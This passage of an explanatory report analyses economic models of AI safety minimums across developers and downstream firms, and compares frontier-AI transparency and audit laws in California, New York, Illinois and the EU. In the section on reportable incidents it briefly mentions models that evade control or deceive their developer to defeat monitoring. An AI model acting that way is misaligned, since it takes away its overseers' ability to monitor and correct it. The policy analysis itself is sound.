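where r_S and r_P are what customers pay for a unit of safety and a unit of performance. Under this condition, both firms would put some money into safety and some into performance without any rule. It always holds when the two kinds of work are independent or help each other. It fails when they get in each other's way so badly that a firm would rather specialise.

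The theorem as printed in *PNAS* puts the harmful minimum just below the developer's own contribution. This appears to be a slip, because the minimum should be just below the safety of the finished product. In the example, a minimum of 0.99 would change nothing, since the downstream firm adds 1 unit without regulation. The appendix to the June 2025 version does describe the minimum as close to the final level.

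The theorem on mutual benefit requires a slightly stricter condition, because k also can't be too negative. If safety and performance strongly support each other, the market may already reward firms for investing in both, so forcing them to do more safety work may not increase their profits, though it would still make the product safer.

The backfiring effect gets weaker as customers care less about safety. If they pay half as much for it, the unregulated safety level in the example falls from 2 to 1, and the range of harmful minimums narrows to 0.75–1. A minimum in that range can reduce safety by at most 0.25 units, rather than 0.5, though this is still a quarter of the unregulated level.

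If safety work also makes performance more expensive and customers prefer performance strongly enough, neither firm does any voluntary safety work, so a minimum has nothing to crowd out. With a = b = 0.25 and k = 0.05, this happens once customers pay five times as much for performance as for safety. A weak minimum is therefore most dangerous in markets where customers already value safety fairly highly, perhaps medical software, and least dangerous where they don't care about it.

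The preprint's simulations produced a plausible division of work when only the downstream firm faced a minimum. The developer spent only on performance and left the downstream firm to bring the product up to the required safety level. As safety and performance work interfered more with each other, the downstream firm lost its incentive to work on performance.

### Several downstream firms

A general-purpose model usually serves many markets. Laufer and colleagues illustrate this with one developer and three downstream firms, which could be in healthcare, law and finance. Each firm has its own costs, but all three face the same safety minimum.

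In the preprint's example, a downstream minimum of 1.2 lowered safety in two of the three markets and lowered total safety across all three. Adding an upstream minimum of 0.8 made the products safer than they were without regulation and did not affect performance. Later versions use a different example, in which the downstream minimum lowers safety in all three markets. Regulating only the developer raises safety slightly in each market, and regulating everyone keeps that gain and also makes the least safe product safer.

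Real rules often cover one sector but not another, and these examples don't consider that case. Giving the developer three identical downstream customers extends the two-firm example to cover it. Without rules, the developer now contributes 3 units, because its work earns revenue in three markets at once. Each downstream firm adds 1, so every product has a safety level of 4.

Suppose the law sets a minimum safety level of 3.6 for medical software alone. The developer cuts its safety contribution from 3 to 2, since that contribution no longer affects how much it earns from medicine. The safety of medical software falls to 3.6, and that of legal and financial software, which the law doesn't cover, falls to 3.

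A stricter medical rule doesn't help the other two markets. If the minimum is 4.5, medical software becomes safer than before, but legal and financial software still fall to 3. So a rule strong enough to make its own sector safer can make products in other sectors less safe. This result holds only if the developer sells the same model to everyone and has no other reason to keep up its standards. If it could sell a separate, safer version to law firms, the damage would be smaller.

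### What the result depends on

The effect of a safety minimum depends on whether it covers the finished product or only the downstream firm's own work. In the model it covers the finished product, so the developer's work counts towards it, and if the developer does less, the downstream firm has to make up the difference. Suppose the law instead required the downstream firm to add 1.6 units itself, however safe the AI model was when it arrived. The developer would still contribute 1 unit, because its work would still raise the product's safety and its own revenue, and total safety would be 2.6 units. A limit on the number of errors a hospital product can make is closer to the first kind of rule, and a requirement that every hospital product go through human review is closer to the second. The drawback of the second kind is that it can force a firm to repeat work the developer has already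 done well.

The economic model also assumes that one firm's safety work can substitute for the other's. Laufer himself casts some doubt on this in Fast Company Middle East, noting that a downstream company can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the base model. If only the developer can fix some dangers, and the legal standard tests for them, the downstream firm won't be able to sell a product built on a base model that still has them, so the developer will have to fix them. If the standard doesn't test for them, the product can pass while those dangers remain. This second case seems more worrying than anything in the economic model, because the measured safety level would not show the loss.

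Higher downstream costs don't have the same protective effect. If the downstream firm's work were four times as expensive as in the example, the unregulated safety level would be 1.25, and minimums from about 0.76 upwards would still reduce safety. The developer would do only enough to keep the downstream firm from giving up.

Another assumption is that the firms can agree to split revenue by a percentage but can't write a contract about safety. If the downstream firm could refuse to pay for a model below an agreed safety level, and a court could check the model's safety, the developer couldn't free-ride. Large buyers may be able to insist on such terms, but a small software company probably can't, and it may have no way to check how safe the model is.

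The effect of a downstream minimum also depends on how developers are paid. Developers commonly charge customers by usage rather than taking a share of their sales. Usage fees may work much like a revenue share if safer products attract more use. But if a developer's income doesn't depend on the safety of the finished product, the developer has no reason in the economic model to do voluntary safety work, so a downstream minimum can't make it do less.

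### Comparisons with existing rules

Laufer describes the model as "not a measure of any existing law". None of its numbers comes from a real company, and a legislator couldn't use it alone to judge whether a proposed standard falls in the harmful range. The legislator would also need to know how safe the products would be without the rule, which is hard to estimate even for people inside the companies. The European Union's AI Act, which he discusses, places duties on both developers and the companies that build applications, so it isn't an example of regulating downstream firms alone.

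The *PNAS* article draws parallels with cases outside AI. In the 1990s, American courts held the internet provider Prodigy liable for defamatory posts because it employed moderators, while CompuServe, which didn't moderate, escaped liability. Congress passed Section 230, which protects internet services from such liability, partly because it feared that companies would stop moderating. The liability rule was badly designed and discouraged care, but it did so by penalizing companies for moderating, which is a different mechanism from companies leaving the work to someone else.

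Amazon's delivery contractors are a closer match. Investigations documented fatal crashes involving these firms and described strict policies that Amazon used to pressure them. Amazon denied liability, saying the contractors were responsible. Some labour regulators have therefore argued for "joint employment", under which both companies share the legal duties, much as both firms face a minimum in the model. The comparison makes it plausible that the more powerful company free-rides. It doesn't show that the rules backfired, which would mean that Amazon would have spent more on safety if its contractors had faced no rules.

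Press coverage has made the result sound more concrete than it is. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* gives the example of developers free-riding by cutting third-party safety audits. Developers might do this, but the model treats safety as a single quantity and does not include audits. The headline also omits the condition that the rules fall mainly on downstream firms.

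### More than one developer

The model's most important omission is probably competition between developers. A downstream firm facing the 1.6 minimum makes 0.16 if its developer contributes nothing and 0.75 if its developer contributes 1 unit. It would therefore switch to a rival developer that still contributed, and the first developer would lose the firm's business to save 0.25 in costs. Laufer and colleagues accept that healthy competition between developers could reduce backfiring for this reason, but they leave it to future work.

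How much protection this gives depends on whether customers can see what they are buying and can easily switch developers. A company that has spent a year adapting one developer's model may tolerate a lot of free-riding before switching to another. Competition could also lead developers to specialise, with one serving customers who want safety and another serving those who want performance. In a different economic model, where competing firms choose how safe to make their products, safety minimums don't lower safety.

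## A model of competing firms in which safety minimums do not lower safety

The result that safety minimums can backfire comes from a model in which the downstream firms don't compete with each other. Tsoy studies a supply chain with one upstream developer (the provider) and several downstream firms that compete for customers. In his model, a safety minimum never makes the product less safe, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms. But a minimum on the provider might not make the product safer, because the firms respond by spending less on safety.

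### How the firms decide

The provider first chooses its safety spending. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee for using the provider's AI model. Next, the firms choose their own safety spending, and finally they decide how much to produce.

Safety spending in this model buys data for safety training, such as examples of requests that the AI should refuse. If the provider collects n data points and a firm adds k of its own, the firm's product is as safe as if it had trained on this many points of the firm's own data:

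k + n^ρ

The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suit a firm's task less well than the firm's own data. One unit of n is the safety the AI model has before any extra training, so the provider pays for only n − 1.

For each unit it produces, a firm pays

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where b is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce and β measures how quickly it reduces them. In the main version, accidents cost the provider nothing. It still has a reason to invest, because firms will pay more for a safer model.

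A firm's best choice is

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here λ is the price of a data point and A measures how much a firm's profit falls when its unit cost rises. At k_m, one more data point costs the firm exactly as much as it saves. Each firm therefore tops up the provider's contribution until the total reaches k_m, and adds nothing if the provider has already gone that far. (The accident curve has the same form as one in a 2002 model of computer security spending by Gordon and Loeb.)

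The target k_m is higher when accidents are expensive, data are cheap or the market is large. It is lower when there are more rivals, because each firm then sells less and has fewer accidents to prevent. If products are moderately similar and doubling the data halves the risk, increasing the number of firms from 2 to 20 cuts k_m roughly in half.

### Who pays, and how much safety results

Suppose ρ = 0.5 and k_m = 10. If the provider's n is 16, it contributes √16 = 4 to each product and every firm adds 6, for a total of 10. If an audit forces n up to 36, the provider contributes 6, the firms add 4, and the total is still 10. Products become safer only when n passes 100. At n = 144, the provider contributes 12 and the firms add nothing, so the total is 12.

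Until the provider has 100 data points, its extra spending only replaces spending by the firms. Shifting spending to the provider can still save money, because its data serve every firm. Suppose there are 20 firms, a data point costs 1 whether the provider or a firm buys it, and each firm pays a flat subscription that gives the provider 40% of the firm's gain from using the model. Without any rule, the provider then chooses 16 data points. One more would save each firm 0.125, or 2.5 across all 20, and the provider would recover 40% of that. This equals the data point's cost of 1.

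Raising n to 36 increases the provider's cost from 15 to 35 and reduces the firms' combined cost from 120 to 80, so the total cost falls from 135 to 115. The products are as safe as before. The firms end up 24 better off and the provider 4 worse off.

The table compares this rule with other policies when doubling the data halves the risk (β = 1). The last column includes any part of the cost that the government pays.

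| Policy | Provider's n | Each firm adds | Total safety | Cost of all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6 | 10 | 135 |
| Upstream minimum, n = 36 | 36 | 4 | 10 | 115 |
| Upstream minimum, n = 144 | 144 | 0 | 12 | 143 |
| Downstream minimum, total of 8 | 16 | 6 | 10 | 135 |
| Downstream minimum, total of 12 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 175 |
| Fines that double b | 16 | 10.1 | 14.1 | 218 |
| Subsidy for half of the firms' data costs | 4 | 12.1 | 14.1 | 246 |
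| Subsidy for half of the provider's data costs | 64 | 2 | 10 | 103 |

### Upstream and downstream minimums

Under an upstream minimum, the provider invests the required amount or what it would have chosen anyway, whichever is larger (Tsoy, Proposition 6.2). The firms choose their own contributions by the same rule as before. Since they never cut those contributions by more than the provider adds, total safety can't fall.

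Proposition 6.1 covers a downstream minimum, which applies to the total safety of the finished product. A minimum at or below k_m changes nothing. If the minimum is above k_m, the provider invests at least as much as before, and the firms add whatever safety is still needed to meet it.

Sometimes the provider invests more, although the rule doesn't bind it directly. With 60 firms in the example and k_m still at 10, the provider would choose an n of about 113 without any rule, which brings every product to 10.6. A downstream minimum of 11 leads it to choose 121, because otherwise all 60 firms would have to buy extra data and would pay the provider lower fees as a result.

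The number of firms also affects which kind of minimum is cheaper. With 20 firms, reaching a safety level of 12 costs 143 through an upstream minimum and 175 through a downstream one. With five firms, the upstream cost is still 143, but the downstream cost falls to 55.

Both kinds of minimum can be too strict. Suppose a perfectly safe AI model would raise each firm's profit by 25, before fees. In the 20-firm example, the provider earns 57 without a rule and 53 when n must be at least 36. With a minimum of 144, it would lose about 10 and leave the market. A downstream minimum above about 23 would also drive it out, because the firms' safety costs would leave too little profit to cover the provider's costs. Tsoy warns that strict rules could slow adoption of AI or drive the provider out.

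### Fines, subsidies and liability

Fines for accidents raise b, and therefore k_m. In the example, the firms do all the extra safety work and the provider stays at 16. Fines also make production less profitable, which can weaken the incentive to invest in safety if the fines are for accidents that no amount of training could prevent.

A subsidy to the firms raises safety as much as the fines do, but the provider cuts its n from 16 to 4. The government now covers half of the cost that the provider spares the firms, so the provider can't charge them as much.

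A subsidy to the provider at first replaces the firms' spending, much as an upstream minimum does. In the example, products don't become safer until the subsidy covers more than 60% of the provider's data costs. A smaller subsidy can still be worthwhile because it lowers the total cost of the data.

An appendix covers provider liability for accidents. If the law only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, safety and profits stay the same, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. Liability for harm that nobody was paying for before usually raises safety spending, with the same exception as for fines. This result depends on the provider and each firm bargaining over the firm's safety spending as well as the fee.

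### When firms spend too much on safety

In the model, competing firms always aim for a higher level of safety than the one that maximises the industry's combined profit. A firm that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs and sells more, but most of the extra sales come from its rivals, so the industry as a whole gains less than the firm does.

Firms can also exceed the level that maximises what Tsoy calls market welfare, which is the industry's profit plus the benefit consumers get from what they buy. This happens when

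γ²(m − 1) + γ > 2

where m is the number of firms and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With two firms it can't happen. With γ = 0.5 it takes at least eight.

The provider tends to make the opposite mistake and do too little. It pays for its data before bargaining starts, and it recovers only part of the benefit to the firms. The firms would gain collectively by paying it to do more, but each negotiates its own fee. If the provider charges by usage instead of by subscription, it does even less, because usage fees discourage production and so leave it with less of the gain. In the 20-firm example with γ = 0.5, its n would be about 10 instead of 16.

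Market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, but another appendix includes it. The table shows what a planner controlling all 21 companies would choose in the same example.

| What the planner maximises | Provider's n | Each firm adds | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (each company decides for itself) | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Industry profit | 26 | 0 | 5.1 |
| Market welfare | 90 | 0 | 9.5 |
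| Market welfare minus consumer harm equal to the firms' own accident costs | 100 | 2.8 | 12.8 |
| Market welfare minus consumer harm nine times those costs | 100 | 18.1 | 28.1 |

The last two rows count only harm that more training could reduce and that fines don't already cover. Once this harm exceeds about 19% of the firms' own reducible accident costs, which is a low threshold, the firms in this example spend too little again. If firms bear a tenth of the total harm, as in the worked example at the start, the best level of safety is almost three times what they provide. The overspending result is therefore a poor argument against a safety minimum wherever accidents seriously hurt people outside the firms.

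Some harm remains however much firms train the AI. A safer model makes production cheaper, so firms sell more and cause more of this remaining harm. If the remaining harm is large enough, counting harm to consumers can lower the best level of safety spending.

More competition does not make products safer, even though firms overspend on safety. Adding rivals lowers k_m, though it lowers the level that maximises industry profit even faster. Competition also reduces safety in the race model covered by UChicago News, but there the reason is that caution slows a firm down, which does not happen in Tsoy's model.

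### Why this model doesn't backfire

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, the downstream firm makes up for a developer that does less on safety only when a minimum binds the downstream firm. In Tsoy's model, firms already make up for the developer up to k_m without any rule, so a minimum below k_m gives the developer no new opportunity to do less.

Tsoy attributes the backfiring to two features of the other model. It makes the simplifying assumption that safety costs rise with the square of the work done, and it doesn't directly model downstream competition or bargaining. But the first version of the backfiring model does include bargaining. Its firms agree on a revenue share before either has done any work, whereas in Tsoy's model they bargain after the provider has invested. This difference in timing might explain the opposite results.

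One way to test this is to change only the deal between the firms in the two-firm example from the backfiring model. If the deal involves bargaining, the firms have equal bargaining power.

| Deal | Safety without a rule | Downstream minimum | Developer's contribution, before and after | Safety with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal revenue split, set in advance | 2 | 1.8 | 1, then 0 | 1.8 |
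| Revenue split, agreed after the developer's work | 2.2 | 2 | 0.86, then 0.67 | 2 |
| Flat fee, agreed after the developer's work | 3 | 2.7 | 1, then 1 | 3 |

Later bargaining makes the developer more careful about leaving safety work to the downstream firm, because a downstream firm with more work ahead of it demands better terms. But when the two firms split revenue, the minimum still lowers safety slightly. Without the minimum, the developer has to leave the downstream firm about 67% of the revenue, partly to motivate it to work on safety. When the law requires that work, the developer can keep more of the revenue, and it gains by doing so little safety work itself that the minimum binds.

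With a flat fee, a minimum below 3 has no effect, and a higher one makes the developer contribute more. For example, a minimum of 3.6 raises its contribution to 1.2. This version has only one downstream firm and keeps the same cost curve, so neither the curve nor the lack of competition is enough to make a minimum lower safety.

The reverse test changes the timing in Tsoy's model and shows that a minimum can lower safety there too. With 200 firms and k_m at 10, the provider chooses an n of about 252, and safety is 15.9. A downstream minimum of 12 changes neither value. But suppose the companies agree in advance that the provider will receive 40% of what each firm saves by using the provider's model, before subtracting the firm's spending on safety data. Without a minimum, the provider still chooses 252. With the minimum of 12, the provider stops investing, each firm adds 11, and safety falls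 to 12.

The timing of bargaining explains much of the difference between the two models, but only because it affects whether the developer loses income by leaving safety work to its customer. When they bargain late, leaving more of that work to the customer lowers the developer's fee. A contract signed in advance could have the same effect if it reduced the developer's income whenever the customer's safety costs rose. The second version of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* leaves other kinds of contract to future work.

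To know which result applies to a real market, a regulator would need to see how developers and their customers set prices. A large customer that renegotiates after each new AI model comes out is closer to Tsoy's firms. A small company on a long contract with a fixed revenue share is more exposed to a safety minimum backfiring.

### Limits of the model

Tsoy's results apply only to everyday errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice. They do not imply that competition or ordinary fines would lead a developer to spend enough on preventing a catastrophe.

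He also assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that work properly and fines large enough to deter any violation. If audits measured the wrong thing and customers relied on them, an upstream minimum could lower safety even in this model. For example, if an audit only counted data points, a provider facing a minimum of 36 could add 20 useless ones to its original 16. Customers that trusted the audit would then cut their own contribution from 6 to 4, and real safety would fall from 10 to 8. Customers that tested the AI model themselves would keep contributing 6.

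The main results assume that the downstream firms are identical. But a hospital supplier might want far more safety than a travel agency, so the same contribution from the provider could satisfy one and leave the other needing to add much more. In an appendix that allows for such differences, behaviour is broadly similar, though the provider's choice is harder to interpret. The model also assumes that using AI changes each firm's costs only slightly and drives no firm out of business, which may not hold in an industry that AI is transforming.

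Tsoy expects that with several providers, safety spending would stay much the same and fees would fall, because a firm with an alternative supplier can bargain harder. He only outlines this extension, which requires some obstacle to switching, such as software a firm has built around one provider's model. Without such an obstacle, price competition would leave the providers with no profit from serving customers.

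Both supply-chain models assume that a downstream firm can't make the AI less safe than it was when the firm received it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that adapting an AI model to improve its performance can damage its safeguards, especially when anyone can download the model. In that case, some of the safety work that an upstream minimum requires would be undone before the product reached a customer.

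## Transparency and audit laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

The supply-chain models assume that a regulator can set a level of safety and check whether a product reaches it. The American state laws on advanced AI instead require the largest developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks, publish the document and follow it. European Union law also requires developers to reduce the risks, but it leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code.

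All these laws let developers choose most of their own safety spending, so that spending is only partly regulated. The main duties fall on upstream developers, which avoids the problem that a safety minimum can backfire when it applies only to downstream firms.

### Who must do what

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one whose corporate group had revenue above $500m in the previous year. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious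 crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including the capabilities it treats as dangerous, its safeguards, and the risks of using its models inside the company. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

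New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) copies most of this. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten topics. Large developers must also tell the state who owns them and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the current version on 27 March 2026. The state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

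Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, adds a yearly independent outside audit, which no other state had required, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit and framework requirements take effect a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, and the European AI Office can also designate smaller models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four such duties: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from attack. The risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which the American laws leave out. Developers can sign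 a code of practice, which has a chapter on safety and security, and use it to show that they comply with the Act.

| Law | Who has the full duties | Deadline for incident reports | Outside audit or evaluation | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500m | 15 days | Optional | $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 |
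| New York RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | Optional | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Yearly audit | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models at or above 10²⁵ operations, or designated ones | 2 to 15 days under the code | Evaluation under the code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

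The Illinois deadline and fines come from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology reseller. CSIS, whose analysis ends before the governor signed the bill, gives the deadline as 15 days.

In California and New York, a frontier developer with less than $500m in revenue must also publish basic facts about its models and report incidents. But only large developers can be fined for failing to do so.

It is unclear how many companies the state laws cover. CSIS, using estimates from May 2026, counts three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because developers often keep their training figures secret.

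### Amounts, safety levels and procedures

None of the four laws requires developers to spend a set amount on safety. Developers must pay a fee in New York, but it funds the regulator. The state laws set procedures. For example, a California developer must describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but it can lawfully use very few.

The duty to have a framework mostly requires the leading developers to do what they already did voluntarily. SB 53's preamble acknowledges that the major developers had adopted frameworks voluntarily, and 20 companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The duty therefore resembles the $0.2bn minimum in the worked example, which changed nothing because the firm was already spending more. A developer with no framework has to produce one, so the law adds to its voluntary work, though perhaps only by the cost of writing a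 document.

The disclosure law in the worked example raised the firm's safety spending by informing customers. Customers learn less from incident reporting in California and New York, because the reports are exempt from public-records law and the states' yearly summaries must leave out the companies' names. A developer may still fear what officials will do with a report, but it has less reason to fear losing customers.

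California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers only deaths or injuries, catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 caused no reported injuries, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it to California unless its agents deceived the company in this way. The EU code, by contrast, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

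Other duties make it harder for developers to break the framework in secret. Developers can't make materially false statements about whether they follow it, although SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. California also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger. CSIS reports that New York's legislators removed similar protection from their bill before it became law.

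Illinois's audits could do the most to expose broken promises. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* describes rules on auditors' access to information and on publishing the results. But Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, doubts that the audits will stay rigorous. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which he considers too vague to guarantee a working system. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible. In his view, only the threat of later lawsuits would discourage a developer from hiring a lenient auditor.

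Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said at a panel discussion in Washington on 1 December that lawmakers first need to define what an audit measures (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection is fair, because an auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised without learning whether those tests would detect a dangerous model.

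### When a promise becomes binding

The requirement that developers follow their own frameworks probably affects incentives more than any other part of the state laws. It makes their promises more believable, because breaking them is now illegal, but also more burdensome, because developers may have to keep them even when circumstances change.

The worked example can show both effects. Left alone, the invented firm spends $0.32bn on safety in calm conditions and $0.18bn in a race that doubles the return on capabilities spending. Suppose customers reward the firm with 20 cents for every dollar of safety spending it promises, as long as they believe the promise. If they believe any promise and nobody checks, the firm can promise $0.50bn, or any other figure, and spend whatever it chooses.

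Now suppose a law forces the firm to keep its promise. If the firm expects calm conditions, it promises to spend $0.37bn on safety, because the net cost of each dollar beyond that would exceed the 20-cent reward. If it expects an even chance of a race, it promises only $0.23bn, because it would have to keep the promise during the race too.

| Situation | Promise ($bn) | Spending in calm conditions ($bn) | Spending in a race ($bn) |
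|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enforces the promise | 0.50, or any other figure | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Enforced, firm expects no race | 0.37 | 0.37 | – |
| Enforced, even chance of a race | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

If the chance of a race is 50%, the published promise falls by more than half, but actual spending never falls. During a race, spending rises by almost $0.05bn, which lowers the accident probability from 0.40% to 0.32%. A developer that weakens its framework has therefore not necessarily become less careful.

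The law does less well if the old promise already influenced the firm's spending. Suppose the firm used to keep an unenforceable promise to spend $0.40bn because its staff would have protested otherwise. In response to the new law, its lawyers cut the promise to $0.23bn. The staff can no longer point to the old promise, so the law crowds out voluntary spending, and spending in calm conditions falls from $0.40bn to $0.32bn.

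A $1m fine would not be enough to make the firm keep even its promise to spend $0.23bn on safety, because during a race it gains about $9m by going back to $0.18bn. But the customers' reward for that promise is worth $46m to the firm, so it would keep its word if a breach was likely to become public and cost it the reward. A lawsuit by the attorney general could therefore matter more for the publicity than for the fine.

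A developer can also escape a promise by changing its framework. SB 53 allows this at any time, provided the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic's rewritten policy, which dropped its pledge to pause, took effect eight weeks after SB 53 did. A compulsory waiting period before a weaker framework took effect would bind developers to their promises for longer, though they would probably respond by promising less to begin with.

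In a forum post, *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Dickens (2026) thinks that laws making companies follow their own frameworks may be better than laws that only make them publish one, but may also lead companies to write "toothless frameworks" that commit them to nothing. From 2028, Illinois's audits could give companies more reason to write vague commitments, because a promise to test "where appropriate" is harder for an auditor to check than a promise to run a particular test before every release.

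The remedy is a minimum standard for what firms promise. New York might set one through its requirement for detail and its regulator's power to write rules. Bullock is cautious, because he sees practical and constitutional limits on how closely a New York financial regulator can supervise software companies in California.

### Frameworks before and after the laws

Testing for these effects would require scoring each developer's framework against the same checklist before and after the laws took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 AI Safety Index*, which CSIS cites, provides a partial baseline. It found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. No comparable scores from after SB 53 took effect seem to exist yet, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

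xAI's framework shows how little SB 53 demands. Bullock describes it as a barebones document that covers the company's practices in cursory and general terms, yet he considers it compliant. California has no realistic way to make xAI match the detail its competitors provide. However, a short framework doesn't tell us what xAI spends on safety, or what it would have published without the law.

Anthropic's rewrite fits the prediction that developers will promise less once promises are enforceable, but competitive pressure explains it at least as well. The wider retreat from safety commitments that ARI describes began before California passed SB 53. The EU's duties also started five months before California's, so even a sudden change in January 2026 could have had more than one legal cause.

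There is also no good comparison group, because the major American developers all do business in California and developers elsewhere differ in many other ways. We can confidently attribute to SB 53 only the things it created, such as the confidential risk summaries sent to the state and the attorney general's power to sue a developer that violates its own framework. We don't know whether the law has changed any developer's safety spending.

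The EU code has a similar problem. A 2025 comparison by researchers at Oxford, cited by CSIS, found that companies' frameworks already matched much of the code. The code may have influenced the companies, or its drafters may have written down what the companies were already doing. CSIS favours a mixture of the two explanations, in which the same companies, academics and campaigners helped write all of the rules.

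### Does any law require adequate safety?

ARI claims that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This is essentially right for California, New York and Illinois. A developer can comply with their laws by publishing a poor framework that covers all the required topics, reporting honestly and following its own plan.

The European rules do include requirements about the level of safety, although nobody has expressed them as a number. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to ensure adequate cybersecurity. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is more specific. Signatories commit to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, to apply appropriate safeguards to keep them acceptable, and to review regularly whether their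 safety framework is adequate.

The code's weakness is that each developer proposes its own test of acceptable risk, though it has to justify that test and the European Commission can challenge it. In the worked example, a firm that counted only its own losses would accept a 0.2% chance of an accident, while a planner who counted everyone's would accept 0.02%. The code will add little to what developers would have chosen anyway if the Commission lets them count only their own losses, but it could become a binding minimum close to the social optimum if the Commission insists that they count everyone's. The Commission has been able to issue fines only since August 2026, so its approach is not yet clear.

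A narrower version of ARI's claim therefore still holds. ARI wants the government to set the standard rather than the developers, and neither the states nor the EU has yet set an independent limit on catastrophic risk.

### Fines and the cost of compliance

For a developer with an annual turnover of $50bn, the largest possible EU fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.5bn. California's maximum fine is $1m per violation, which equals about ten minutes of the developer's turnover.

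California and New York both considered higher fines than they settled on. Amendments cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10m to $1m, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum from $10m to $1m for a first violation and from $30m to $3m for later ones.

There seem to be no reliable figures for what one developer spends on compliance. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600bn by 2035. But about $561bn of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, rests on CCIA's own assumptions and gives almost no information about the cost of writing a safety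 framework.

Suppose the $50bn developer employs 40 people on compliance at $500,000 each and pays $5m for audits. It would spend $25m in total, or 0.05% of its turnover. Now suppose it ignored the law for a year, publishing no framework, releasing five models without reports and skipping four quarterly summaries. If courts in each state counted these as ten violations, the maximum fines would be $10m in California, $28m in New York and $28m in Illinois. The total of $66m exceeds the cost of complying, but not by much once the company allows for the chance that nobody sues or that a court imposes less than the maximum.

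A developer will probably file the paperwork anyway, since openly refusing would damage its reputation and provoke harsher laws. The fines matter more when a framework requires something expensive. Suppose the developer has promised to delay any model that fails a safety test, and a new model that would raise turnover by 10% fails. A two-week delay would cost about $190m in sales, which makes a $1m fine trivial by comparison. The maximum EU fine would deter the developer from breaking its promise if it saw at least a one-in-eight chance of paying it.

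The low cost of compliance also weakens the case against these laws. In the worked example, an accident does $1,000bn of harm, so even if all $25m went on useless paperwork, the law would pay for itself by lowering the accident probability from 0.2% to 0.1975%. Whistleblower protection or the fear of an audit could plausibly lower it that much, though no one has measured the effect.

### Federal bills that would override the states

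A federal law could replace all three state laws, and Congress has considered several versions. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The White House also opposed a Utah bill similar to SB 53, calling it "unfixable" in February 2026, and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

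In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, it offered federal rules that Bullock considers stronger than the states' in one important respect. The Department of Commerce could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which would stop a developer from complying with a nearly empty one. Licensed auditors would also judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, as well as whether it had followed its own plan.

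Bullock still thought the draft would do more harm than good, mainly because it would block stronger state laws in the following years. He also found it unclear what would happen to a developer whose auditor judged its safeguards inadequate.

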